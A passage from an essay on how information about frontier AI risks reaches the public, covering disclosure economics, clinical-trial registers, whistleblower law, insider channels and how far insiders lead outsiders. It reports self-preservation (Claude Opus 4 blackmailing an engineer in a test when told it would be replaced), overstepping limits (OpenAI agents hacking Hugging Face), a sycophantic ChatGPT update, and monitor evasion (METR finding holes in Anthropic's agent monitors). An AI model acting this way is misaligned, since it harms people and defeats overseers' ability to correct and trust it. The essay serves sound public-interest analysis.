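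None of this answers WIRED's sources, who complained about papers that did not appear. Publishing more papers can't show whether OpenAI dropped others. Google has also adopted a reporting line like the one Cunningham's colleagues disliked. In 2026 it moved its 90-person AI responsibility team from DeepMind to global affairs, which led to fears for the team's independence, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*.

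### Bad news that companies do publish

Frontier developers usually release a new model with a system card or model card, a report on what the model can do and how the company tested it. Some of these reports are frank about troubling behavior. In May 2025, Anthropic voluntarily disclosed that its model Claude Opus 4, placed in a fictional office and told that it would be replaced, tried to blackmail an engineer in 84% of runs of one version of the test. Newspapers around the world reported the finding.

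That same month OpenAI explained why an update had made ChatGPT excessively flattering. It admitted that some expert testers had said before the launch that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and that it had released the update anyway because users in trials liked it. Outsiders complain that they never hear internal facts like these. OpenAI itself also disclosed, in July 2026, that its agents had hacked Hugging Face.

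But ChatGPT's users had already noticed the flattery, and Hugging Face knew that somebody had broken in. A company gives up less by explaining a failure that outsiders have seen or are likely to hear about. The blackmail test is better evidence of candour, because outsiders would probably not have found out about it otherwise.

Published promises also give critics grounds to accuse a company of breaking them. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) on 2 April that one was "forthcoming", but a week later it had still not appeared. OpenAI had also been weeks late with the report on its Deep Research model. Google published its card later in April, but in August 60 British lawmakers signed a letter accusing the company of breaking its safety commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*).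 They could make the accusation because Google had put its commitments in writing, but they had no way to enforce them. Since January 2026 California has required developers to publish a safety report by the time they release a model, so the same delay there could now lead to a fine.

### When silence gives a company away, and when it doesn't

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of a respectable argument that company approval does no harm.

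Suppose every company has tested its model and received a quality score between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. A company can hide its score but can't forge it. If every company kept quiet, readers would assume the average, 0.5, so companies above 0.5 would gain by publishing. Readers would then know that the silent companies scored below 0.5 and would assume 0.25, so those above 0.25 would publish too. This continues until only a company with the worst possible score has no reason to publish. A company that blocked an unflattering paper would gain nothing, because readers would assume the worst.

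In 1985 the accounting theorist Ronald Dye dropped the assumption that readers know whether a company has any evidence. In his model, a company may be silent because it ran no test, so readers can't tell an honest company with nothing to report from one that is hiding a bad result.

Let *p* be the probability that evidence exists, and let *t* be the score that readers attribute to a silent company. A company that has evidence publishes it if the score is above *t* and hides it otherwise. For every company in the market, a share 1 − *p* has no evidence, and these companies average ½. A further share *pt* has a score below *t* and hides it, and these average *t*/2. Readers who reason correctly will take the average over both groups:

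*t* = [(1 − *p*)/2 + *pt*²/2] ÷ [(1 − *p*) + *pt*]

Multiplying out gives

*pt*²/2 + (1 − *p*)*t* − (1 − *p*)/2 = 0

With *p* = 0.5, this becomes *t*² + 2*t* − 1 = 0, so *t* is √2 − 1, or about 0.41. The table shows what happens as evidence becomes more common.

| Chance that evidence exists (*p*) | Cutoff below which companies hide it (*t*) | Companies hiding a bad score, out of 100 | Share of silent companies that are hiding one |
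|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 21 | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 22 | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 9 | 90% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | None are silent |

Surprisingly, the number of companies hiding a bad score (third column) does not fall when the share that test rises from half to nine in ten. This is because more companies have a score to hide, even though each has a narrower range of scores worth hiding. Encouraging more developers to test therefore does little for the public until nearly all of them test and readers know that they do.

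A rule that reveals whether a company ran a test works much better. Readers can then distinguish companies that didn't run the test from those that did but won't disclose the results, and Grossman and Milgrom's argument applies to the second group. Companies need not publish their scores, and they give up little secrecy, because the name and date of a test are far less useful to a rival or an attacker than its contents. By the same reasoning, readers could have learned more from METR's pilot if it had not let companies leave silently.

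Both models overestimate how suspicious readers are of silence. Film studios sometimes release a film without showing it to critics first, usually because it is bad, and a suspicious audience would stay at home. Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2012), in *To Review or Not to Review?*, found that these films earned 10 to 30% more in America than comparable films that critics had seen, because audiences were not suspicious enough. Companies also have innocent reasons to withhold good results, such as protecting a technique, which makes it even harder for readers to tell when a company is hiding a bad one.

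### What drug companies publish about their drugs

Medicine offers a better test of company-approved publication than AI does, because drug companies pay for many of the trials of their own products and researchers have studied the consequences for decades. *Constraints on Publication Rights in Industry-Initiated Clinical Trials* (Gøtzsche et al., 2006) compared the plans for 44 trials with the papers that followed. In 22 of the trials, the sponsor owned the data, had to approve the manuscript, or both. None of the papers mentioned these restrictions.

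In *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, Lundh and colleagues (2017) pooled earlier research and found that company-sponsored studies were 27% more likely than others to report that the product worked, and 34% more likely to reach a favourable conclusion overall. This does not prove that sponsors bury bad results, because they may instead choose to test promising drugs or compare them with weak alternatives.

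Turner and colleagues (2008) got closer to the answer in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials*. Companies that want to sell a drug in America must tell the Food and Drug Administration about the trials they ran, including the failures. So the researchers started with the agency's files on 12 antidepressants, which covered 74 trials, and looked for each trial in the journals.

| The agency's verdict on the trial | Trials | Published in line with the verdict | Published as if positive | Not published |
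|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

A doctor who read only the journals would have seen 51 trials, 94% of them apparently successful. The agency had reviewed 74 trials and considered 51% of them successful. On average, the published papers made the drugs look about a third more effective than the full record did. Journal editors prefer striking results, and Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies, authors or editors were responsible for each missing trial, but the doctor would be misled in any case.

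The reporting of unsuccessful trials has improved since. From 2005 the leading medical journals refused to publish a trial unless its sponsor had entered it in a public register before enrolling patients, and a 2007 American law required registration for many trials. When Turner and colleagues repeated the analysis in 2022 with four newer antidepressants, 7 of the 15 unsuccessful trials had been published as unsuccessful.

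Registers also stop researchers from choosing afterwards which result to emphasise. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, studied 55 large heart trials funded by an American government institute. Before 2000, 17 of 30 found a significant benefit. After 2000, when researchers had to register their main measure of success in advance, 2 of 25 did. Registration may not explain the whole drop, because treatments may also have become harder to improve on.

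Nobody can repeat Turner's study on frontier developers, because no outside body has a list of the safety tests they have run. A public register could provide that list. Before each major test, a developer would file its name, purpose and planned length, and afterwards the date it finished. The developer could keep the tasks and results secret. The engineer's company could still truthfully announce that it had tested its model for hacking and found no serious risk, but anybody could look up the entry and see that the test was planned for ten days but ran for only four.

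Somebody would have to decide which tests count, since a developer may run thousands of small automated ones in a week. A company could also run informal tests before it registered anything. Its managers could plan only four days of testing from the start, but reporters could then at least ask why another developer had planned ten.

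## The case for letting employees speak for themselves

A public register could show that a company stopped a ten-day safety test on day four, but only somebody who was there could say that managers stopped it to meet a launch date. People who want employees to be free to speak argue that employees should be able to say this themselves, unedited, because every other channel relies on someone with a reason to soften it. Companies choose what to tell one another through the Frontier Model Forum. The editors of an incident report remove the company's name. METR needs the companies' goodwill to get access. A company's own reviewers would probably delete the managers' reason for stopping the test.

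Supporters add that insiders tend to notice trouble before regulators do. The trouble is often conduct that is "dangerous but not yet illegal", as 22 campaign groups put it in a letter to Congress that appears in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Most supporters want worried employees to be able to go to the authorities safely, and to the public if the authorities do nothing, but not to publish everything they know.

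Employees who object inside the company already take a risk. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it fired her for discriminating against a male employee, which she denies, and not because of her objections. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and her former colleagues may not be able to either.

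### What a contract cannot forbid

Confidentiality agreements often sound stricter than the law allows. A 2016 American law bars trade-secret lawsuits and prosecutions against people who reveal a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §1833* notes that the law also protects contractors and consultants, but doesn't excuse breaking into a computer to get the material. The law doesn't cover telling a journalist or reporting something dangerous but legal.

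The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, forbids anyone to hinder a person from reporting a possible violation of securities law to its staff, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. If a tip leads to a successful case, the SEC can pay the person who sent it 10 to 30% of the money the government collects, according to Jenner & Block's *Key Takeaways from the SEC’s Latest Enforcement Sweep*.

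Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* points out that the rule also applies to private companies. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 over agreements that required departing staff to waive any right to a whistleblower award. In July 2024 a lawyer for anonymous whistleblowers told the SEC that OpenAI's agreements did the same and also barred staff from talking to the agency, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Stifled Whistleblower Reports to SEC, Letter Warns* (2024). OpenAI denied ever trying to stop anyone from going to regulators. The engineer could use this route only if her company had misled investors, for example by raising money based on tests it hadn't finished.

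American labour law lets most employees, though not supervisors, join together to complain about their working conditions, even to the press. It gives much less protection to complaints about the employer's product. During a contract dispute, technicians at a television station in Charlotte, North Carolina, handed out leaflets that called the station's programmes second-rate but didn't mention the dispute. The Supreme Court ruled in 1953 that the station could fire them. Engineers who say that launch deadlines are forcing them to work through the night are probably protected, but those who say only that the model is dangerous are in a position more like that of the technicians.

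The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces this law, ruled in 2023 that employers may not even offer ordinary employees a severance agreement with broad confidentiality and non-disparagement clauses. But the board often reverses such rulings when its members change.

### California's two groups of employees

SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, bars frontier developers from making contracts that prevent protected reports and from punishing the people who make them, according to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that what employees can report depends on their job. Any employee can report a violation of SB 53, such as a misleading statement about catastrophic risk or a failure to follow the company's published safety framework. Only a "covered employee", meaning someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical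 safety incidents, can report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law.

Nobody yet knows how many people qualify. LawAI thinks a court could read the wording to cover only a few members of the safety team, or everyone with some responsibility for information security. The California State Assembly analysis shows that legislators removed contractors from the bill, so they don't qualify, even though companies often hire contractors to attack their models and find weak points.

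The danger must also meet the law's high threshold for a catastrophic risk, with all the harm coming from a single incident. LawAI notes that a risk of 49 deaths apparently wouldn't count. The state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating, a trivial amount for a frontier developer. A lawsuit by the employee is a bigger threat, because she can win damages and the law shifts the burden of proof to the company.

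The engineer would have a good case if her company had promised ten days of hacking tests in its safety framework, because she could report a broken promise without proving any danger. If the company had promised only "appropriate" testing, she would have to argue that its published safety report was misleading. That is harder, since the law excuses statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

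Either way, she would have to report to officials or to people inside the company. SB 53 doesn't protect her if she calls a newspaper. It does require large developers to set up an anonymous internal channel, give monthly updates to anyone who reports through it, and brief the board every quarter.

### Going public in Europe

The European Union sometimes protects people who go to the press. Its 2019 whistleblowing directive covers contractors, former staff and job applicants. A person who has reported a breach of EU law to the authorities can go public if the authorities take no appropriate action within three months, or six in some cases. A person can go public straight away if the breach may pose an imminent or obvious danger to the public. Someone who meets these conditions isn't liable if the disclosure breaks a confidentiality agreement or reveals a trade secret. The AI Act extends the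 directive to breaches of its own rules, and in late 2025 the EU launched a tool for reporting them securely, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*.

Britain's own law, passed in 1998, matters because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. It voids any contract term that would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure, and it covers dangers to the health or safety of even one person. The conditions for going to the press are stricter than those for reporting to a regulator. At least on paper, DeepMind's London staff can say more in public than an engineer in San Francisco.

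| Law | What a person can report | Who can hear it |
|---|---|---|
| US trade-secret immunity | A suspected violation of law | Officials and lawyers, in confidence |
| SEC rule | A possible violation of securities law | SEC staff |
| US labour law | Working conditions, usually together with colleagues | Anyone, including the press |
| California's SB 53 | A violation of the law or, for some employees, a catastrophic danger | Officials and people inside the company |
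| EU directive | A breach of EU law, including the AI Act | The company and the authorities; in some cases, the public |

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Republican Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect people who report that AI poses a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. Federal employees have had similar protection for decades. A whistleblower could go to a manager, a regulator, the Attorney General or any member of Congress, and the company couldn't use a confidentiality agreement to punish them. If the company fired them for the report, they could get their job back and twice the pay they had lost.

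Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but find several gaps in it. They wrote for the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a group that helps and campaigns for AI insiders. Their most serious complaint is that an employee must show that the company failed to "appropriately respond" to the danger. No other federal whistleblower law requires this, and a company could call almost any response appropriate. The bill covers violations of federal law but not state law, so it wouldn't protect somebody who reported a breach of SB 53. It also leaves out testers like METR's, who may see a company's secrets without working for it.

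It also doesn't protect anyone who goes public. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to add this protection for cases where other channels have failed or would be futile, or where the danger is serious and imminent, which is close to the European rule. Even with that change, the engineer might not qualify, because she doesn't know what the last six days of tests would have shown and would struggle to describe a specific danger.

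In June 2026 Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the defence bill, which Congress passes every year. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the proposal's best chance of a vote. By mid-October the full House and a Senate committee had passed their versions of the bill, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026). The full Senate had not yet passed its version, and the protections were not law.

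### What "A Right to Warn" asked for

The thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who signed the "Right to Warn" letter in June 2024, six of them anonymously, asked AI companies to promise four things:

1. not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks, or take away vested equity because of such criticism
2. to provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation
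3. to let current and former staff raise concerns in public, as long as they protect trade secrets
4. not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed

The letter accepted that people should try the anonymous process first, once a good one existed. Companies have made some progress towards the first two promises. OpenAI dropped its non-disparagement clause for most departing employees, set up a hotline and published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024. Transformer found the policy vague about how it protects anyone, and noted that reports go through the company's legal team, which would also have to defend the company against those reports.

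The fourth promise is much harder for a company to make, because the employee would decide when the other processes had failed. A cautious employee might wait years, while an impatient one might give the board a week. The European directive deals with this by setting a deadline, but the letter didn't set one.

Critics thought the letter had little substance. Platformer complained that people who sign such letters don't connect their general fears to particular products and decisions. It predicted that readers would see in the letter whatever they already believed about AI safety. The signatories blamed their confidentiality agreements, which they said "block us from voicing our concerns".

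Both explanations have some support. Neel Nanda, the only person who signed by name while working for either company, wrote at the time that he had nothing he wanted to warn about. He signed because he thought companies building such a powerful technology should have to earn the public's trust. But another signatory, William Saunders, told a Senate subcommittee in September 2024 that for long periods OpenAI had security holes that would have let him or hundreds of other engineers steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. Anyone with access to OpenAI's systems could have checked this. The letter, published three months earlier, would have been better if it had included something this specific.

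### Asking an expert without giving away secrets

An insider may not know whether what she has seen is worth a warning, and asking an outside expert can be risky. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher whom OpenAI reportedly fired in April 2024 for leaking, later said the leak was a brainstorming document he had shared with three outside researchers for feedback.

AIWI runs a free service called Third Opinion for people in this position. AIWI's *Third Opinion* describes how it works:

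1. The insider writes a question that contains no confidential information and nothing that would identify her or her employer.
2. She submits it anonymously, from a private computer, through Tor, a network that hides where a message comes from. She gets a code for logging back in, because the service keeps no email address.
3. Staff help her to improve the question, sometimes over an anonymous call, and they agree with her on which independent experts to ask.
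4. The experts see the question only after they agree to keep it confidential.
5. Staff pass on the answers, which can take several weeks, and any follow-up questions.
6. She decides what to do next. If she wants to go further, the service can connect her with a support organisation, where legal privilege can cover what she reveals.

The service deletes the conversation after 21 days without activity. In its worked example, an employee called Tom worries that his company doesn't publish the results of its model tests. He first asks, "Should my lab publish their model evals?" Staff help him rephrase this to ask when a company should publish such results and what other leading companies have done. The experts can answer that without knowing where he works.

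The engineer could ask experts when it is reasonable to stop a planned hacking test early, and what a company should then say in its safety report. If they told her that most hacking abilities show up in the first two days, she might decide her managers had made a sensible choice. If they told her that the hardest tasks usually come last, she would have a much better reason to complain and a better argument to make to her managers.

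Third Opinion can improve what the public hears later by discouraging false alarms and giving people with a real concern the confidence to raise it. It doesn't inform the public directly, except that experts may let a question influence their own research. AIWI doesn't guarantee that the experts will be right, and it admits that no system is completely secure. A question worded to hide the company's identity may also be too general to get a useful answer.

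### Leaving information in a safe

Psst, a non-profit, helps people who have something to disclose but don't want to be the first or only one to come forward. An employee can put what she knows, even a small piece, into an encrypted digital safe. Psst looks for deposits from other people at the same organisation, and if two match, the employees no longer have to act alone. Employees can also ask for a lawyer or an introduction to a journalist.

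Psst received about 100 requests for help in its first year, including 55 deposits in a test version of the safe, according to GIJN's *New Tools to Reduce the Risks for Whistleblowers*. In its first case, Psst helped a Microsoft employee expose, in The Atlantic, the company's AI contracts with oil companies. Psst also helped Attaullah Baig, a former head of security at WhatsApp, who is suing Meta for allegedly ignoring serious security flaws. Most of the people who contacted Psst wanted to talk to a lawyer immediately. The matching had found at least one pair of colleagues with similar concerns.

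Matching depends on how many people use the safe. Besides the engineer, perhaps seven people knew that the company had planned ten days of tests. If each of them independently has a 10% chance of making a deposit, there is about a 52% chance that at least one deposit will match hers (1 − 0.9⁷). If each has only a 2% chance, the chance of a match falls to about 13%. Psst could therefore become much more useful if more people in the industry heard of it. A match would also give a reporter two witnesses, although two people in the same meeting might both have misunderstood it.

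### What some Anthropic employees believe

Employees can talk to a reporter who promises not to print their names. People often call this speaking off the record, but strictly that means the reporter can't publish what they say at all. Journalists usually call this arrangement speaking on background. The reporter can check that the source works at the company, compare several accounts and describe what insiders think. Employees can say whether they think their company is moving too fast without revealing a trade secret, though saying so to a journalist may still break the company's rules.

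The public then has to rely on the reporter's choice of sources and summary of their views. In *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (2026), Axios reported on 25 November that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. The article also cited past remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, publicly supported keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic.

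Anthropic replied that it trains its model, Claude, not to undermine human oversight. Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026). He said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes and that letting it complete a task, such as driving a car, is very different from letting it govern society. Axios stood by its report.

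These statements could all be true. Anthropic described how it trains Claude and Amodei described his own opinions, but neither reply establishes what some employees believe. "Some" could mean four people or four hundred. Believing that people will hand over power is also very different from believing that they should. An employee who expects it may dread it, and people reading a headline about surrender could easily mistake her warning for a wish.

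If those employees had published a few paragraphs under their own names, readers could have seen which decisions they had in mind and what conditions they would attach. Without such statements, reporters could at least print the question they asked, how many people they asked and how many gave each answer. A company can't reasonably call any of that a trade secret. The counts might still identify people on a small team, so a reporter might have to combine answers from several teams.

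### More than 1,300 signatures

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a one-sentence statement about the pace of AI development. Unlike with a background interview, readers can see exactly what the signatories agreed to, and a single sentence is hard to summarise unfairly. The statement contained no company secrets, and a company that might fire one outspoken engineer would find it much harder to fire hundreds.

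A signature on a public statement shows that someone was willing to be publicly associated with it, but not why or how strongly they feel. One signatory may have watched managers cut a safety test short, while another may work on billing software and know only what has been in the news. A statement that many people can sign also tends to leave out the questions that would divide them, such as how much to slow AI development and who should decide.

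The total can mislead too. 1,300 signatures is one in ten if 13,000 people could have signed, but one in 40 if 52,000 could have. The people who didn't sign may have disagreed, worried about their careers or never seen the statement. A count of signatures can't separate these groups, but a secret ballot of all employees could.

Executives also signed, which makes the statement harder to interpret. A junior researcher who publicly contradicts her employer takes a risk, so her signature is good evidence that she means it. If her boss has already signed, she risks much less, and she may even feel that she ought to sign. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board brought back Altman, whom it had just fired. Many of them surely meant it, but Platformer notes that they also had shares that could be worth millions of dollars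 if he returned. Few people would also want to be among the 70 or so who hadn't signed when he came back.

An executive who signs may also be announcing company policy, or hoping to influence a law that would affect competitors. In September, subscribers sued four AI companies over an alleged agreement to slow down. They cite a July statement by senior staff, apparently this one, as evidence about the companies, though many signatories probably considered it a personal opinion.

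Supporters can reply that executives know more than almost anyone about the pressure to release models quickly, so excluding them would be odd. The organisers of a statement could list executives separately and report how many people signed before the first executive did, since those early signatures would be the most informative.

### Who can afford to speak

Critics often say the people who speak out are unrepresentative. They are more likely to work on safety, to have left already or to be unhappy with their managers. They also need to be able to risk losing their jobs. A foreign engineer who loses hers may have to leave the country, and Gitau and colleagues point out that the federal bill would not explicitly stop a company from using her visa against her.

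This objection is serious for claims about what AI researchers in general believe, and it applies to both *Pacing the Frontier* and the Axios report. It is much weaker against claims about events. If the engineer says that her managers stopped the test on day four, one witness can be enough, even if she isn't typical of AI researchers. Stronger legal protection would also make the people who speak out more representative, since those with less money or less secure visas could join them.

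It would also help to know how often people use the companies' internal channels. According to Transformer, AIWI founder Karl Koch has asked companies to publish how many reports they receive and what happens to them. OpenAI had not committed to this when it published its policy. Journalists find that most whistleblowers come to them only after an official channel has failed, so these numbers could show whether the few who go public are cranks or are among many who have raised concerns internally.

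### Checking what an insider says

Outsiders can't check a claim that comes without evidence, and insiders often can't produce the evidence safely. Frances Haugen copied thousands of pages of Facebook's internal documents before she left in 2021, so reporters could quote the company's own research. Jennifer Gibson, a co-founder of Psst, told GIJN that technology companies responded by locking down their information and watching employees more closely, so people now come to her with smaller pieces of the story. Documents have also become less convincing because AI makes them easier to forge.

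But an insider doesn't have to prove a claim herself if she can tell somebody else where to look. Erika Cheung worked in a laboratory at Theranos, an American company that claimed its machines could run many blood tests on a few drops of blood. She had signed a confidentiality agreement, and after she left, the company's lawyers threatened to sue her. In September 2015 she wrote to the federal agency that regulates laboratories and described what she had seen, including problems with the quality checks on the machines. Inspectors visited that autumn and found faults so serious that the agency warned of immediate danger to patients. Theranos later voided tens of thousands of test results.

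Cheung's letter worked because it was specific and because inspectors had the legal power to enter the laboratory. American AI companies have no equivalent inspector, so a similar letter about a frontier model might not lead to an investigation, which is a good reason to combine employee speech with outside review. If the engineer wrote that her team had planned ten days of tests and completed four, METR could ask to see the original plan, and a reporter could ask the company to confirm both numbers. The company could refuse, but it would struggle to argue that disclosing them was dangerous.

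## How much do insiders know that the public does not?

The five channels for getting knowledge out of AI companies are worth the trouble only if outsiders lack something that matters. The engineer with the shortened test knows the fact that her team completed four of ten days of testing. She also knows about her company's practice, because she has seen how readily her managers drop a safety test when a launch date moves. And she has a judgement about how dangerous the model is. An outsider may be well informed about one of these and ignorant of another, and arguments about how much more insiders know often mix them up.

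### A crystal ball that sees 2.5 months ahead

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, has tried to quantify the gap in an estimate he drafted and a colleague edited. *How useful is the information you get* (Buck and Anders) compares two options. Shlegeris could take a job at a frontier developer and learn everything an employee there normally learns, or he could have a crystal ball that shows him all the information about AI he would otherwise have in *n* months' time. The estimate is of how large *n* would have to be for him to value the two equally.

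He estimates that insiders are 2.5 months ahead of the public. The median estimate from the company staff he asked was similar, though he isn't very sure of it and would like somebody to run a proper survey.

He thinks the most valuable private knowledge concerns safety work, such as how companies train a model's character, what goes wrong when they do, and how they prevent misuse. Some employees he knows moderately changed their views on the risk of misaligned AI after seeing this material, while others say it made little difference. He ranks early knowledge of what new models can do second. OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept its first reasoning model, o1, secret for ten months. Competition now pushes companies to release models sooner. He ranks technical methods last. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, aren't far behind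 the best closed ones, so he doubts that the companies have much secret technical knowledge.

Readers challenged that last reason. The research group Epoch AI estimates that open models have lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, which seems to support Shlegeris. But *How far behind are open models* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in hacking ability at six to seven months. The closed companies' lead is therefore probably longer than four months, but it may not come from secret knowledge, since they also have much more computing power.

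Another reader pointed out that an employee can run experiments and question the colleagues who ran others, which is more useful than reading every internal document. A third reader thought the job could make people less well informed in some ways, because staff who believe that only their company knows how to produce some ability may stop reading outsiders' work on it.

The 2.5 months is the amount of future news Shlegeris would accept in return for a set of secrets. It is not a delay after which everything inside a company becomes public, because some of those secrets will never come out. For example, if nobody ever disclosed the six missing days of the engineer's test, he could not learn about them from any amount of future news.

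He is also unusually well informed for an outsider. Company researchers regularly tell him things their employers wouldn't mind him knowing, and occasionally more. A state legislator has no such contacts and would need to see much further into the future to know as much as an employee. For the general public, the gap is probably at least 2.5 months.

### Models that only their makers can use

OpenAI's work in mathematics shows how far an internal model can be ahead of the released ones. On 1 August 2026 the company published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a set of new results obtained with an internal version of its next major model. That model, GPT-6 Astra, came out in early September, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026), so OpenAI's staff had a lead of at least five weeks over the public.

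A month later OpenAI was ahead again. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 6 October the company posted 722 manuscripts by a model it had not released. The model had already produced September's proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. OpenAI said it was working to release the model responsibly. A week earlier, an advisory group of mathematicians had asked AI companies to stop testing hard problems on private models, warning of a "two-tier system where labs outrun the rest of the field".

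Outsiders knew that this model existed because OpenAI advertised it. They could read the proofs, and a computer could check many of them. But they couldn't try the model on their own problems, and OpenAI chose which of the model's abilities to show them. A company has much more reason to announce a famous proof than to announce that its model has become better at deceiving testers.

Employees don't always see new abilities coming either. In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) quotes a thread by Noam Brown, who worked on the model. Brown wrote that people at a frontier lab "usually know where frontier capabilities are months before anyone else", but that this result had surprised even many researchers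 at OpenAI.

Facts about capabilities tend to reach the public within weeks or months, because companies want to sell their models. But Shlegeris expects the gap to shrink for a while and then grow, once a company's own AI speeds up its research so much that the company can do without releasing its best model. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), 17 of the 25 researchers interviewed expected companies or governments to keep more of the systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use.

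A fixed delay also matters more as research speeds up. If Anthropic now develops AI about twice as fast as it did a year ago, as METR's November assessment suggests, a 2.5-month delay now covers about as much progress as a five-month delay did then.

### How the safeguards really run

Outsiders know far less about practice. In April 2025 *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) noted that nobody outside could tell whether companies assess their internal models as thoroughly as the ones they release. A year later, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, found that there was still no standard way to report on them. They listed what they thought developers should disclose, including:

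- how long internal models usually work without a human steering them
- what share of the changes to the company's training systems a human expert reviews
- whether anyone has tested if a model can consistently fool the software that monitors it
- roughly how many employees can use the models, and which uses the company forbids

Most of these questions could be answered in round numbers without helping a rival much, and Charnock and colleagues propose sending the more sensitive details to regulators or trusted reviewers. The answers matter even to people who never use an internal model. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that companies use internal models to build their next products, so decisions that no outsider can examine help determine what everyone else gets and when.

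Insiders can also be wrong about how well their company's safeguards work in practice. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic's staff presumably hadn't known about them. An employee who says the monitoring works may be sincere but mistaken, so even insiders' claims about it need to be checked.

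The Foundation Model Transparency Index roughly measures what companies disclose. Researchers from Stanford and other universities score developers on 100 indicators, from the sources of their training data to their usage policies. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gives the results of all three editions.

| Edition | Companies scored | Average out of 100 | How the researchers got the information |
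|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | From what companies had already published |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | From reports that companies submitted, often with new disclosures |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | From companies' reports, or from public material where companies sent none |

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models. In 2025 Meta's score fell by 29 points, OpenAI's by 14, Google's by six and Anthropic's by five. IBM scored 95, so a company can disclose much more than these four and stay in business, although IBM isn't racing to build the most capable models.

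Part of the fall comes from changes to the indicators. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers changed them in 2025 and made several stricter. But companies also cooperated less. Of those contacted, 74% agreed to submit a report in 2024, but only 30% did in 2025. Some also stopped publishing information they had published before. AI21 Labs, for example, stopped disclosing how much computing power and energy it used for training.

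Many of the indicators concern matters such as copyright and energy use, so a low score doesn't mean that a company is hiding a danger. But one indicator, the overlap between a company's training data and the tests it reported, is directly relevant to safety claims, and no company disclosed it adequately. A model trained on the test questions will get a score that overstates its ability, and only the developer can find out how often that happened.

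### What employees already say in public

The best evidence that the gap between insiders and the public is small concerns opinions. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto formerly at Anthropic, told Canada's parliament that employees of AI companies discuss their views on Twitter. "It's not a secret insider opinion," he said, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. He had asked engineers what they would do once they succeeded and no longer had jobs. One expected to click "accept suggestion" all day, and another looked forward to a holiday. Duvenaud concluded that nobody had thought it through. That is worth knowing, but no confidentiality agreement had kept it from the public.

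Some facts also get out through rumour. Shlegeris often hears good gossip about one company from friends at another. In November 2023 the press reported that OpenAI had a project called Q*, which led to o1 ten months later. Readers learned the project's name and that some people at OpenAI were excited about it, but they had to guess the rest.

Gossip mostly spreads among people who already know one another. Neither gossip nor published research prepared Congress for the models' progress in hacking. Some of what the public doesn't know is therefore not secret, and ending every confidentiality agreement in the industry would not make it better known. Employees post freely on Twitter about the future of humanity but much less freely about what happens in meetings at work, so the public can't learn from their posts how often a company cuts its tests short.

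### Do insiders judge the danger better?

A person can know more than others and still draw worse conclusions. Field and colleagues found a clear divide in interviews they held in August and September 2025. Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a fairly clear path to AI that automates AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles and worried less about explosive growth.

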